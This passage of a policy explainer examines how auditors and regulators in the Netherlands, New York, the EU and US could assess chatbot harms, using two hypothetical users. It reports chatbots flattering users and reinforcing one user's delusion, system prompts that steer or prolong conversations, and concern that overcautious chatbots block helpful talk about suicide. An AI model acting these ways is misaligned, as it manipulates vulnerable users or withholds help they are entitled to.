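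A year later, the court applied its framework to nine algorithms, including one that helps process applications for rent allowance. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes risks ranging from poor control over an algorithm's performance to bias and data leaks. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work on the shortcomings with the organisations concerned.

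For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit also asked which AI systems the government had. Seventy organisations listed 433 systems, of which 167 were still experimental. Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, appeared in the public register of algorithms. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and they had an incentive to classify systems as low risk. The court planned to look next at algorithms used by customs and the police.

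In 2023, New York state auditors concluded that New York City lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). Another audit in 2026 highlighted the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest yearly list contained a record number of tools.

Auditors need an inventory of which officials use AI before they can test those officials. With one, a state auditor could run a test that few others can. Suppose officials decide on rent allowance with an algorithm's advice. Auditors could give them 50 old applications, switch the algorithm off for half, and put a few wrong recommendations among the rest. The law determines the right answer to each application, so the auditors could count the mistakes. They would learn how often officials accept bad advice and how well they decide without the algorithm. To learn whether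 the officials had become worse at deciding, they would also need results from a test done before the algorithm was introduced.

### The New York audit of a regulator

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement.

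New York City staff reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential cases concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

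The 17 were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the figures don't mean that half the companies broke the law. But both teams examined the same companies, so the difference can't be due to missing information. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. An auditor who asked only whether the department carried out reviews would have found that it did.

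The 32 companies were also unusual in having published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found bias audits from only 18. It couldn't determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law gives employers a good deal of discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

The auditors also tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department received very few complaints, but because the hotline was so unreliable, this was poor evidence that employers were complying. If complaints about chatbots were lost as often, the hypothetical one-in-80 chance that an acute harm leads to a report would fall to about one in 320.

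The department agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It cited limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This defence is weak because the department had missed most of the potential violations in the files it reviewed. The comptroller could not force it to do more.

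Auditors could test a chatbot regulator in the same way. They could file invented complaints based on cases like Owen's, see where the complaints ended up, and ask independent clinicians to reread a sample of closed files.

### GAO's briefing on chatbots and mental health

On 20 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a short briefing on chatbots and mental health in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* series. It describes how general chatbots tend to flatter users and reinforce their views. There is no universal way to turn this tendency off, but users can change their settings or prompts, and companies can adjust the model's instructions and the rewards used in training. Some developers added safeguards after reports linked chatbots to self-harm, but experts told GAO that some of these may not work and that safeguards may not keep up with the technology.

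GAO was also cautious about chatbots built for mental health support. Two companies have advertised that the FDA gave their products a designation that allows faster review, but this doesn't guarantee approval. Some companies report randomised trials, and experts want more high-quality ones before anyone considers replacing professional care with chatbots. GAO lists potential harm, unproven effectiveness and changing regulation as the main challenges. The briefing is relevant to Owen, whose chatbot agreed with him for six weeks, but has little bearing on Ines, who never asked for emotional support.

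A spotlight explains a technology to Congress and the public, whereas a full audit examines what an agency has done and usually recommends changes. GAO's September 2026 report *Cybersecurity* called on the Department of Health and Human Services to strengthen its oversight and security controls for the national suicide and crisis line. The department has 180 days after such a report to tell Congress what it has done about the recommendations, and GAO then tracks whether it carries them out.

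GAO can also make recommendations to Congress. According to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress*, legislators can respond with steps such as passing laws or holding hearings. The chatbot briefing does not require any agency to act or reply, but a committee that reads it could ask for a full audit.

### Audits of companies under the Digital Services Act

Each of the largest online services in the EU must pay a firm of its choice to audit it every year. The Commission has now designated ChatGPT as one of these services, so it will have to be audited too. The first services to fall under these rules had to comply from August 2023 and published their audits in late November 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in spring 2028.

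The auditor must have relevant expertise. It must not have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same service for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

The standard is *reasonable assurance*, which auditors also use for company accounts. It means the auditor is highly confident, but not certain, that the conclusions are right. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the overall opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The company must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information.

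The DSA requires companies to assess risks, including "serious negative consequences" for people's physical and mental well-being. In the published audits, auditors give an opinion on how a company carried out this duty, but don't measure its users' well-being. A positive opinion means that the company looked for the risks with reasonable care. A company that looked in good faith and found nothing could therefore receive one while its users' judgement was getting worse.

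The law requires a company's measures against a risk to be "effective", so auditors can't ignore results altogether. But it sets no numerical threshold for how effective a measure against, say, emotional dependence must be. Under the Commission's audit rules, the company gives the auditor any benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject them but has few alternatives. If OpenAI's benchmark were the share of worrying conversations in which ChatGPT suggests professional help, an auditor could verify that figure without learning whether anyone got help.

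### Who pays the auditor

An audit firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, published in 2013. For about half the factories, chosen at random, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements.

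These auditors were about 80% less likely than the others to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much was due to the money and how much to the repeat measurements.

The EU could adopt the whole arrangement. The Commission could collect a fee from each large service, assign an auditor at random and pay a second team to redo part of the work, much as the New York comptroller's staff did when they rechecked the 32 companies. Few firms know how to audit a chatbot, and a newly assigned one would have to learn the product from the beginning. That drawback seems small given how much the Indian auditors' reports changed.

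### Why audits suit procedures better than effects

The auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit for pollution and instruments to measure it. GAO's auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, list up to four parts of a finding: the *condition*, or what the auditors observed; the *criterion*, or what they should have observed; the cause of the difference; and its effect. Suppose auditors established that heavy users' unaided writing had declined by 0.05 SD. That would be a condition, but they would have no criterion to compare it with, because no law or professional standard sets how much decline is acceptable.

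Procedures are easier to audit because someone has usually written them down. An auditor can check, for example, whether a company assessed a risk before launching a feature. Researchers can also write their own criteria. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for *system prompts*, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user types anything. They checked 3,249 instructions in 88 commercial products against eight criteria, including truthfulness, privacy and freedom from manipulation. About 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users, such as one to "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking". Only 24% had protective instructions under all eight criteria.

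An audit like this could reveal that a companion app instructs its model to keep lonely people talking. But a chatbot may not follow its instructions, or may behave well without them. The criteria may also miss gradual harms. The researchers classed "Do what has been asked; nothing more, nothing less" as protective because it respects the user's wishes. Ines asked for finished drafts, and a chatbot that followed this instruction would have kept writing them for her.

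Measuring an effect doesn't help much if nobody has set a limit. New York's bias audits calculate an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool accepts 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. The employer has to publish that number, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 still complies.

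A similar rule might still be useful for chatbots. A law could require large companies to test a random sample of consenting users without AI every year and publish the results, with no pass mark. The auditor would check how the company chose the sample, how many people dropped out, and whether anyone had a chatbot open during the test. Legislators could later use the results to debate how much loss is acceptable.

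Some professions already have a criterion that auditors could use. European guidelines have long set a minimum adenoma detection rate of 25% for colonoscopy, and the Polish endoscopists' rate without AI fell below it. The figures may not be strictly comparable, because the guideline applies to particular groups of patients. A hospital auditor could still apply the minimum if the hospital kept separate results for colonoscopies done without AI.

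For acute harms, clinicians could write a standard for how a chatbot should respond to someone like Owen. The Stanford University research group SPIRALS wants trusted independent evaluators, benchmarks that draw on clinical expertise, and a requirement that developers give external auditors access to their models. Auditors could then send a chatbot six weeks of messages like Owen's and grade the replies. The grades would be somewhat rough, since clinicians don't always agree on what a good reply is.

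A government can also give auditors a criterion by stating a goal. The Netherlands Court of Audit checks every year whether ministers' policies have produced the desired results, according to its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). If a minister promised that chatbots in schools would not make pupils worse at writing unaided, the court could check whether the promise had been kept. It would have much less to test if the minister promised only to "embrace AI responsibly".

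### An audit that could start now

No auditor can yet say how much cognitive harm is too much, but an auditor could check whether any public agency is measuring it. In the United States, this would fall to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does most of its work at the request of congressional committees or because a law requires it. GAO would not need data from AI companies for this.

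| Question | Evidence | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Is any agency responsible for tracking how chatbots affect thinking? | Legal mandates, plans, interviews with officials | Federal standards that tell agencies to identify and respond to risks to their objectives |
| Does any national survey record AI use and also test people without AI? | Questionnaires and test designs | The survey's stated purpose |
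| Could that survey detect a small loss? | Sample size, dropout rate, how often it tests the same people | The smallest loss that the agency says it wants to detect |
| What happens to a complaint about delusions? | Test complaints and closed files | The agency's own procedures |
| What has the FTC done with the chatbot companies' answers to its orders? | Study plans and staff time | The purpose that the FTC gave for the study |

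Auditors should redo some of the agencies' work, as they did in New York. For example, an agency might tell GAO that it monitors the problem with a yearly test of 2,000 adults, half of them chatbot users. By the standard formula, that test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.125 SD or more. It would probably miss a loss of 0.05 SD, however carefully the agency ran it.

The condition in such a finding might be that several agencies test people's memory or reasoning, but none also records how those people use AI. The criterion would be that agencies should identify risks to their own objectives, and a health or education agency could hardly argue that the public's ability to think is irrelevant to its own. The cause may be that each agency assumed another was responsible. The effect would be that Congress has to legislate using other evidence, much of which comes from short studies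 or from the companies themselves, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out in a report on chatbots and mental health.

GAO's recommendations could be specific and fairly cheap to carry out. It could tell one agency to take the lead, another to add questions about AI to a survey that already tests people, and both to publish what size of loss they could detect. It could also suggest that Congress fund long-term studies, an option the Congressional Research Service also raises.

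An agency might reply that the evidence of harm is too weak to justify the expense. That could be reasonable, and the audit would at least put the decision and its reasons on record. It would be worse if the agency added one vague question to a survey and declared the recommendation closed. GAO could guard against this by stating in advance what would count as implementing the recommendation, such as a supervised test with enough people to detect a loss of 0.05 standard deviations.

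The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's institutions, could ask the European Commission similar questions about its AI Office. National auditors could ask their own governments. Those in countries preparing for the next international survey of adult skills would need to start soon, because a question about AI cannot be added once the interviews begin in 2028.

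## What regulators may act on and how much proof they need

Even with good evidence that a chatbot harms people, a regulator can act only if the law it enforces covers that kind of harm and the evidence meets the law's test. Under some laws, the regulator has to show only that a company broke a rule, such as one requiring age checks, while under others it must show that the company neglected a foreseeable risk, or that a practice has injured people or is likely to. Legislators wrote these laws mostly with children, deception or sudden injury in mind, so the laws help people like Owen more than people like Ines.

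### Proving that a chatbot caused an injury

Someone who sues a company for damages usually has to show that its product more likely than not caused the injury. That can be impossible when the harm is gradual, even if it is common.

In the invented country where chatbots lower the reasoning ability of 20 million users by 0.1 SD, the share of those users below a critical line rises from 2.28% to 2.87%. For any one user below the line, the chance that chatbots are the reason is:

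(2.87 − 2.28) / 2.87 = 0.21

About 574,000 users are below the line, roughly 120,000 of them because of chatbots. Nobody can tell which ones, so the chance that a chatbot is the cause is only 21% for each user. If these figures were the only evidence, all 574,000 would lose in court, because a claim needs a chance above 50%. The chance passes 50% only when a product more than doubles the risk, and some American courts have used that as a rule of thumb in cases about drugs and chemicals.

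Owen would have more evidence to show a court. If a million users had 300 first psychotic episodes in a year instead of the usual 250, the chance that the chatbot caused Owen's episode would be only one in six on those figures alone. But his delusion is about delivery codes that the chatbot called significant, and his messages show how the belief grew. If his doctors also found no earlier illness, a judge might reasonably conclude that the chatbot was to blame.

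Regulators often have an easier task because many of their laws let them act on a risk to the public without proving what happened to one person.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must be met:

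1. A company puts an AI system on the market, or someone uses one.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. That behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

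There must also be a "plausible causal link" between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. That seems easier to meet than the test Owen would face if he sued.

Owen's case clearly meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because nobody at the company set out to convince him that the codes carried messages. But the ban can apply even without an intention to manipulate, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative behaviour from human feedback. Chatbots may learn to flatter users in this way. A company has a defence if the manipulation was "merely incidental" and the company had taken appropriate precautions, so the case might depend on what the company knew about delusions and what it did about them.

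To meet the third condition, a regulator would have to identify a decision, such as staying up all night to study the codes. It would also have to show that the chatbot went beyond "lawful persuasion", a limit that Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* highlights. The fourth condition should be easier to meet, because significant harm includes psychological harm, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Owen's case is therefore arguable but far from certain. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives more blatant examples, including chatbots that promote self-harm.

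Ines's case fails at the second condition. The chatbot openly did what she asked, and it used no trick to make her ask.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines, the Commission says it wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so large. But eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission's guidelines also stress the precautionary principle, which generally favours acting before the proof is complete.

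### Systemic risks and serious incidents

The AI Act also makes developers of the most advanced models assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which *Article 3* defines to include "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health or on society as a whole. No one has to have been injured, so a widespread loss of reasoning or writing skill could in principle qualify.

However, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could object that people would get just as out of practice using a much weaker model that writes passable briefing notes. A regulator might answer that people hand over more of their thinking to more capable models, but would need evidence.

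The European Commission lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers must address. The EU's code of practice for these models describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. This definition fits a propaganda campaign much better than it fits the cases of Owen or Ines, so a developer could test thoroughly for harmful manipulation without learning anything about either of them.

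A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to, among other things, a death or serious harm to someone's health. Owen's breakdown could qualify. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems from the duty on developers of models with systemic risk. General chatbots are not normally high-risk systems, so the developer's duty is the relevant one for Owen. But the developer would have to find out that he was in hospital and connect this to its model, and his doctors don't have to tell it. Ines has no such incident to report, because her skill faded while the chatbot worked as designed.

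Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, require changes, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. In serious cases, it can ask the developer to withdraw the model. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. With access to a model, the office could test whether it gives dangerous replies to someone like Owen, but testing for gradual harm would also require human participants.

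### Well-being under the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot that the Commission has designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission can act without proving that any user suffered if it thinks OpenAI has failed to assess or reduce a serious risk to users' mental well-being.

In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. Nobody had shown that the app made anyone addicted, but the European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed that risk before the launch. It also threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and in August made a binding commitment not to bring them back.

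The Commission could use the same approach if OpenAI launched a feature that made ChatGPT more likely to agree with users without considering people like Owen. The Commission would first have to establish that the DSA covers private chats as well as web searches. Even then, Ines's case would be difficult. She isn't distressed and her work is good, so "mental well-being" would have to include an ability she rarely needs.

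### The FTC's test for unfairness

In the United States, the FTC can stop a practice as unfair only if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it.

This test came partly from an earlier dispute over protecting children. In 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television adverts for sugary food during children's programmes. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that the Washington Post accused the FTC of trying to become a "great national nanny", and that Congress cut back the agency's powers. The FTC set out the three-part test in a policy statement in 1980, and Congress made it law in 1994.

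**Substantial injury** usually means loss of money or harm to health. Owen's injury would qualify as harm to his health. The 1980 statement says that emotional harm is not normally enough, but it accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, which describes gradual harm almost exactly.

**Avoidability** is harder to establish. The company could argue that Owen could have stopped after the first week, though that argument gets weaker once he can no longer recognise that something is wrong. Ines could have written every third note herself, so to show that she couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss, the FTC would need evidence that users don't notice it. Bastani's trial offers some evidence, since students in it learned less without realising it.

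**Benefits** count heavily in the company's favour. Suppose a chatbot saves Ines 50 hours a year, worth $1,500 at $30 an hour, and her loss of skill costs her $300. The chatbot as a whole is clearly worth having, but the FTC can assess a single practice instead. If the chatbot asked users for an outline before writing a draft, Ines might spend an extra five hours a year, worth $150, and avoid the loss. Leaving that step out would then save her $150 and cost her $300. The FTC would still have to prove the $300, and no study comes close to providing such a figure.

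### Deception and current investigations

A deception case requires much less proof. The FTC has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, but not that it injured anyone. Companies also need evidence for factual claims before they make them.

The FTC has applied this rule to claims that a product improves people's thinking. In 2016 the company behind Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle FTC charges that it had deceived customers. It had advertised that the games would help people perform better at work and school and delay mental decline, and the FTC alleged that it lacked the science to support this. If a chatbot company advertised that its product made people better writers, the FTC could ask for evidence, and the company would have to test how well users write without the chatbot. A company can avoid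 needing such tests by promising only faster work.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the investigation began in the summer. On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands concern possible violations of consumer protection law. Curi adds that the FTC plans to make senior executives testify, though the demands are mainly about security rather than users' thinking.

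State attorneys general have also relied largely on deception claims. On the same day as the FTC's demands, a group of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Florida had already sued in June, claiming, according to JCOTS, that OpenAI's marketing led people to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

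Even a successful investigation may come too late to change a company. Several states began investigating Character.AI after the lawsuit over the 14-year-old's death in 2024 and found potential violations, but by October 2026 the company was bankrupt. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general warn that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. They want any sale to include protections for children and for the private conversations the company holds.

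### Medical-device and data-protection law

Medical-device law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Before selling a new type of device for treating depression in the United States, a company must show the FDA that the device is reasonably safe and effective. Whether a product counts as a device depends largely on what the company says it is for, so the law rarely covers general chatbots like the ones Owen and Ines used.

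Laws on professional licences can fill part of this gap. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical authorities sued Character.AI over a chatbot called "Emilie" that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". They can argue that the chatbot practised medicine without a licence, whether or not it made a patient worse.

Data-protection authorities can also act without proof of injury. In February 2023 Italy's authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It later fined the company €5 million for using people's data without a legal basis, giving a poor privacy notice and not checking users' ages. Mills sees the age checks as the most immediate test for other companies.

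The Italian authority intervened much sooner than it could have if it had needed to prove psychological harm. But a company can correct all these violations and still offer adults the same chatbot. Adult users would have better privacy, but the chatbot would affect their judgement in the same way as before.

### Chatbot laws in 16 states

New York passed the first American law specifically on chatbots in 2025, and California soon followed with SB 243. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had such laws. JCOTS finds that most proposals would require companies to regularly remind users that a chatbot is not human, respond to signs of suicide or self-harm, and keep chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals. Many would also require annual reports and add protections for minors, such as limits on sexual content and unpredictable rewards.

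A regulator can enforce most of these rules without proving harm, because it only has to check, for example, whether a reminder appeared. But Owen already knew he was talking to a machine. He never mentioned suicide either, so the crisis rules might not have applied to him. Ines may have no protection, since many of the laws exempt business productivity tools.

The focus on minors also has a political explanation. A White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. The FTC has also warned that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with certain state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A state that ordered chatbots to challenge adults' false beliefs might therefore provoke a dispute with the federal government.

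The American constitution's protection of free speech could raise the standard of proof further. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against selling violent video games to minors. California could not show that the games directly caused harm, and studies that found only small correlations did not persuade the Court. If judges treat a chatbot's answers as speech, a state that restricts them may need far better evidence of gradual harm than anyone now has. In May 2025, at an early stage of the Character.AI lawsuit, a federal judge declined to decide whether such answers are speech. Companion chatbot companies have since settled five wrongful-death cases, according to Mills, and settlements don't set precedents.

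### Britain, Australia and China

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. In 2024 it said the Act covers chatbots that search the web, let users share the chatbot's output with one another, or can produce pornography. Owen's private conversations could fall outside all three categories. In February 2026 the government announced it would extend the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots. Those rules would cover a chatbot that encouraged suicide, but not one that told someone delivery codes are significant, because saying that isn't illegal.

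Australia's eSafety Commissioner administers an industry code that covers companion chatbots and focuses on keeping harmful material from children. In October 2025 the commissioner ordered four companion chatbot companies to explain how they protect children. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares the code with the New York and California laws and with OpenAI's own policies. It finds that Australia is strong on restricting access and holding companies to account, but could do more about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. It also finds that OpenAI does more about those relationships but offers little accountability.

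China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that would go further for adults. Companies offering human-like AI would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene in extreme cases, and remind people to take a break after two hours. Companies could not design the AI with the goal of replacing users' social lives or making them dependent. Such rules might have interrupted Owen, but they would also require companies to monitor every user's emotional state. They would not apply to a tool that only wrote Ines's notes.

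The table compares the main European and American laws.

| Law | Harm covered | What a regulator must show | Remedy | First use or start date | Owen | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | Significant harm from distorted behaviour | A manipulative technique and a plausible causal link | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | AI Office enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Possibly | No |
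| AI Act, advanced models | Systemic risks | Failure to assess or reduce a risk | Changes, withdrawal, fine of up to €15 million or 3% | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Possibly | Only on a broad reading |
| DSA | Serious effects on well-being | Failure to assess or reduce a risk | Binding commitments, fine of up to 6% | TikTok Lite, 2024; ChatGPT from January 2027 | Possibly | Unlikely |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Substantial injury | Likely injury that users can't avoid and benefits don't outweigh | Order to change the practice | AI investigation confirmed in September 2026 | Possibly | In theory |
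| FTC Act, deception | Misleading claims | A misleading claim that matters to consumers | Order, sometimes payments | Lumosity, 2016 | If the company misled him | If the company misled her |
| US medical-device law | Unsafe or ineffective treatment | A medical purpose; the company must then prove safety | No sale without authorisation | No mental health chatbot authorised by November 2026 | No | No |
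| EU data protection | Misuse of personal data | A broken data rule | Orders, fine of up to 4% | Replika, 2023 | Indirectly | No |
| State chatbot laws | Mainly self-harm, dependence and harm to minors | Usually a missing safeguard | Penalties; private lawsuits in some states | New York law, 2025 | Partly | No |

### Adults who lose a skill

None of these laws was designed for an adult who gradually loses a skill by using a product that does what she wants. Fraser and colleagues find that current chatbot rules tend to focus on "discrete harms". They propose a general duty of care, which would require companies to look after their users even where no specific rule applied. This duty could cover loss of skill, but a company would have little idea how to comply. It might have to refuse to write Ines's notes, or it might only have to tell her that she could get out of practice.

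There is also a good argument for leaving adults alone. People give up skills all the time, and Ines may prefer the hours she saves. A regulator that tried to preserve her writing skills would be deciding what she ought to be good at. This argument is weaker if she doesn't know what she is losing, which is a reason to inform her before restricting anything.

Regulators have a much stronger case for intervening when other people depend on the skill. In 2013, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after flight data suggested that manual flying errors were increasing. It didn't have to prove that autopilots had caused any particular crash. Pilots already need a licence and regular tests, so regulators had a standard and a way to check it. Even so, the transport department's inspector general found in 2016 that the FAA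 could not readily tell how often airline pilots flew by hand.

Medicine could follow the same model by having doctors who use AI take occasional tests without it. The AI Act may add some pressure, because it requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent and that the systems help them stay aware of automation bias. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Once the rules apply, a hospital would struggle to argue that its endoscopists could oversee the software if they could no longer find growths without it, but no such rule applies to a housing charity.

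### Whether to wait for better evidence

JCOTS recommends legislating now, and bases much of its case on the history of social media. By its account, companies' voluntary promises did little, research was too slow to guide policy, and companies withheld data that would have helped. American states began passing laws on social media only within the last three years. Much of what the public knows about the companies came from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. In one lawsuit, New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading people about safety.

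The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because JCOTS itself describes the independent evidence linking social media to poor mental health as unsettled. A review it cites, which covered more than 80 earlier reviews and studies, found only a small negative correlation and a lot of weak research. If the average effect is that small, waiting may have done less harm than JCOTS implies. The verdict against Meta shows that the company misled people, but not that its product harmed a generation.

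JCOTS has a better argument that doesn't depend on averages. Well-documented harm to individuals has often been enough to change the rules for other unsafe products, and the same should apply when a chatbot encourages a delusion or a suicide. This argument justifies protections for people like Owen, but it doesn't apply to a harm that no individual case can reveal.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, warns against a "legislative reflex" to protect children from every new technology. It argues that vague definitions of harm invite lawsuits, which could lead companies to block helpful conversations about suicide or eating disorders. Shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, so an overcautious chatbot could also lead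 to deaths. That concern is serious, but the availability of chatbots doesn't prove that they are a good substitute for treatment.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. ITIF accepts that recent deaths show a clear need for effective rules to protect children. Both support crisis referrals, better parental controls and more research, and neither wants chatbots posing as licensed therapists.

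One disagreement is about which chatbots to regulate. ITIF wants rules on emotional attachment to apply to companion apps but not to general assistants. In a test that JCOTS cites, researchers posed as teenagers in crisis to 25 chatbots. General assistants referred them to specific help in 73% of cases, compared with 11% for companions, so ITIF is right that companions are riskier in some respects. But far more American teenagers use ChatGPT (59%) than Character.AI (9%), and Owen also used a general chatbot. JCOTS suggests exempting products with demonstrated safeguards, whatever their label, which seems a better way to avoid needless rules.

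ITIF and JCOTS also disagree about flattery. ITIF advises legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy", whereas JCOTS wants every chatbot to flatter less by default, with other versions available to users who have an account. The evidence favours JCOTS, since *Who's in Charge?* found that sycophantic validation was the most common source of distorted views of reality. Adults would also remain free to choose a different version.

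### The cost of being wrong

A legislator who acts may burden people for nothing, and one who waits may allow a harm to continue. A simple rule is to act when the probability that the harm is real exceeds:

C / (C + B)

Here C is what the measure costs if there is no harm, and B is its net saving if the harm is real. Suppose break reminders cost a state's users $2 million a year in wasted time, and would prevent $20 million of harm if the harm is real. Then B is $18 million, and reminders are worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2 / 20, or 10%. Suppose banning chatbots for minors would cost $90 million in lost learning and convenience, and would have a net saving of $30 million if the harm is real. The threshold for a ban is then 90 / 120, or 75%. Someone who thinks the harm is 50% likely should therefore support the reminders and oppose the ban.

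ITIF's doubts about effectiveness also matter to this calculation, because even a cheap rule can be a bad one if people click past the reminders. If the reminders had only a one-in-ten chance of working, they would save $2 million on average even if the harm was real, which would only just cover their cost.

A child who never learns to build an argument may find it difficult to catch up, so regulators have reason to act earlier for children than for adults like Ines, who once had the skill and can probably recover some of it. If a rule turns out to be useless, the state can repeal it, though this can be hard, especially once companies have built their products around it.

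### Rules that also produce evidence

Some measures are worth taking partly because they reduce the uncertainty. SB 796, a bill Virginia considered in 2026, would have required companies to report to the attorney general, within 15 days, any deaths, suicide attempts or psychiatric emergencies linked to a chatbot. These reports would have included a case like Owen's, which California's annual count of crisis referrals leaves out. The bill would also have required companies to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk.

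JCOTS also recommends that Virginia's mental health department collect data on crises from local clinics. With two independent sources, the state could estimate how many cases both had missed. Suppose companies report 40 psychiatric emergencies, clinics report 60, and 12 appear on both lists. The companies found 12 of the clinics' 60 cases, or 20%. If they found the same share of all cases, the true total would be 40 / 0.2, or 200. The two lists together contain 88 different cases, so both would have missed 112.

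This method needs enough detail to match cases across the lists, which raises privacy problems. It also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. The most dramatic cases probably appear on both, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate would still be far more informative than either list alone.

Researchers could also gather evidence by comparing psychiatric emergencies in states with and without chatbot laws, before and after each law took effect. But companies may find it easier to change a product nationwide than for 16 states, and then there would be little difference to measure. States could improve the comparison by coordinating their start dates, or by requiring companies to introduce a new safeguard for a random half of users first.

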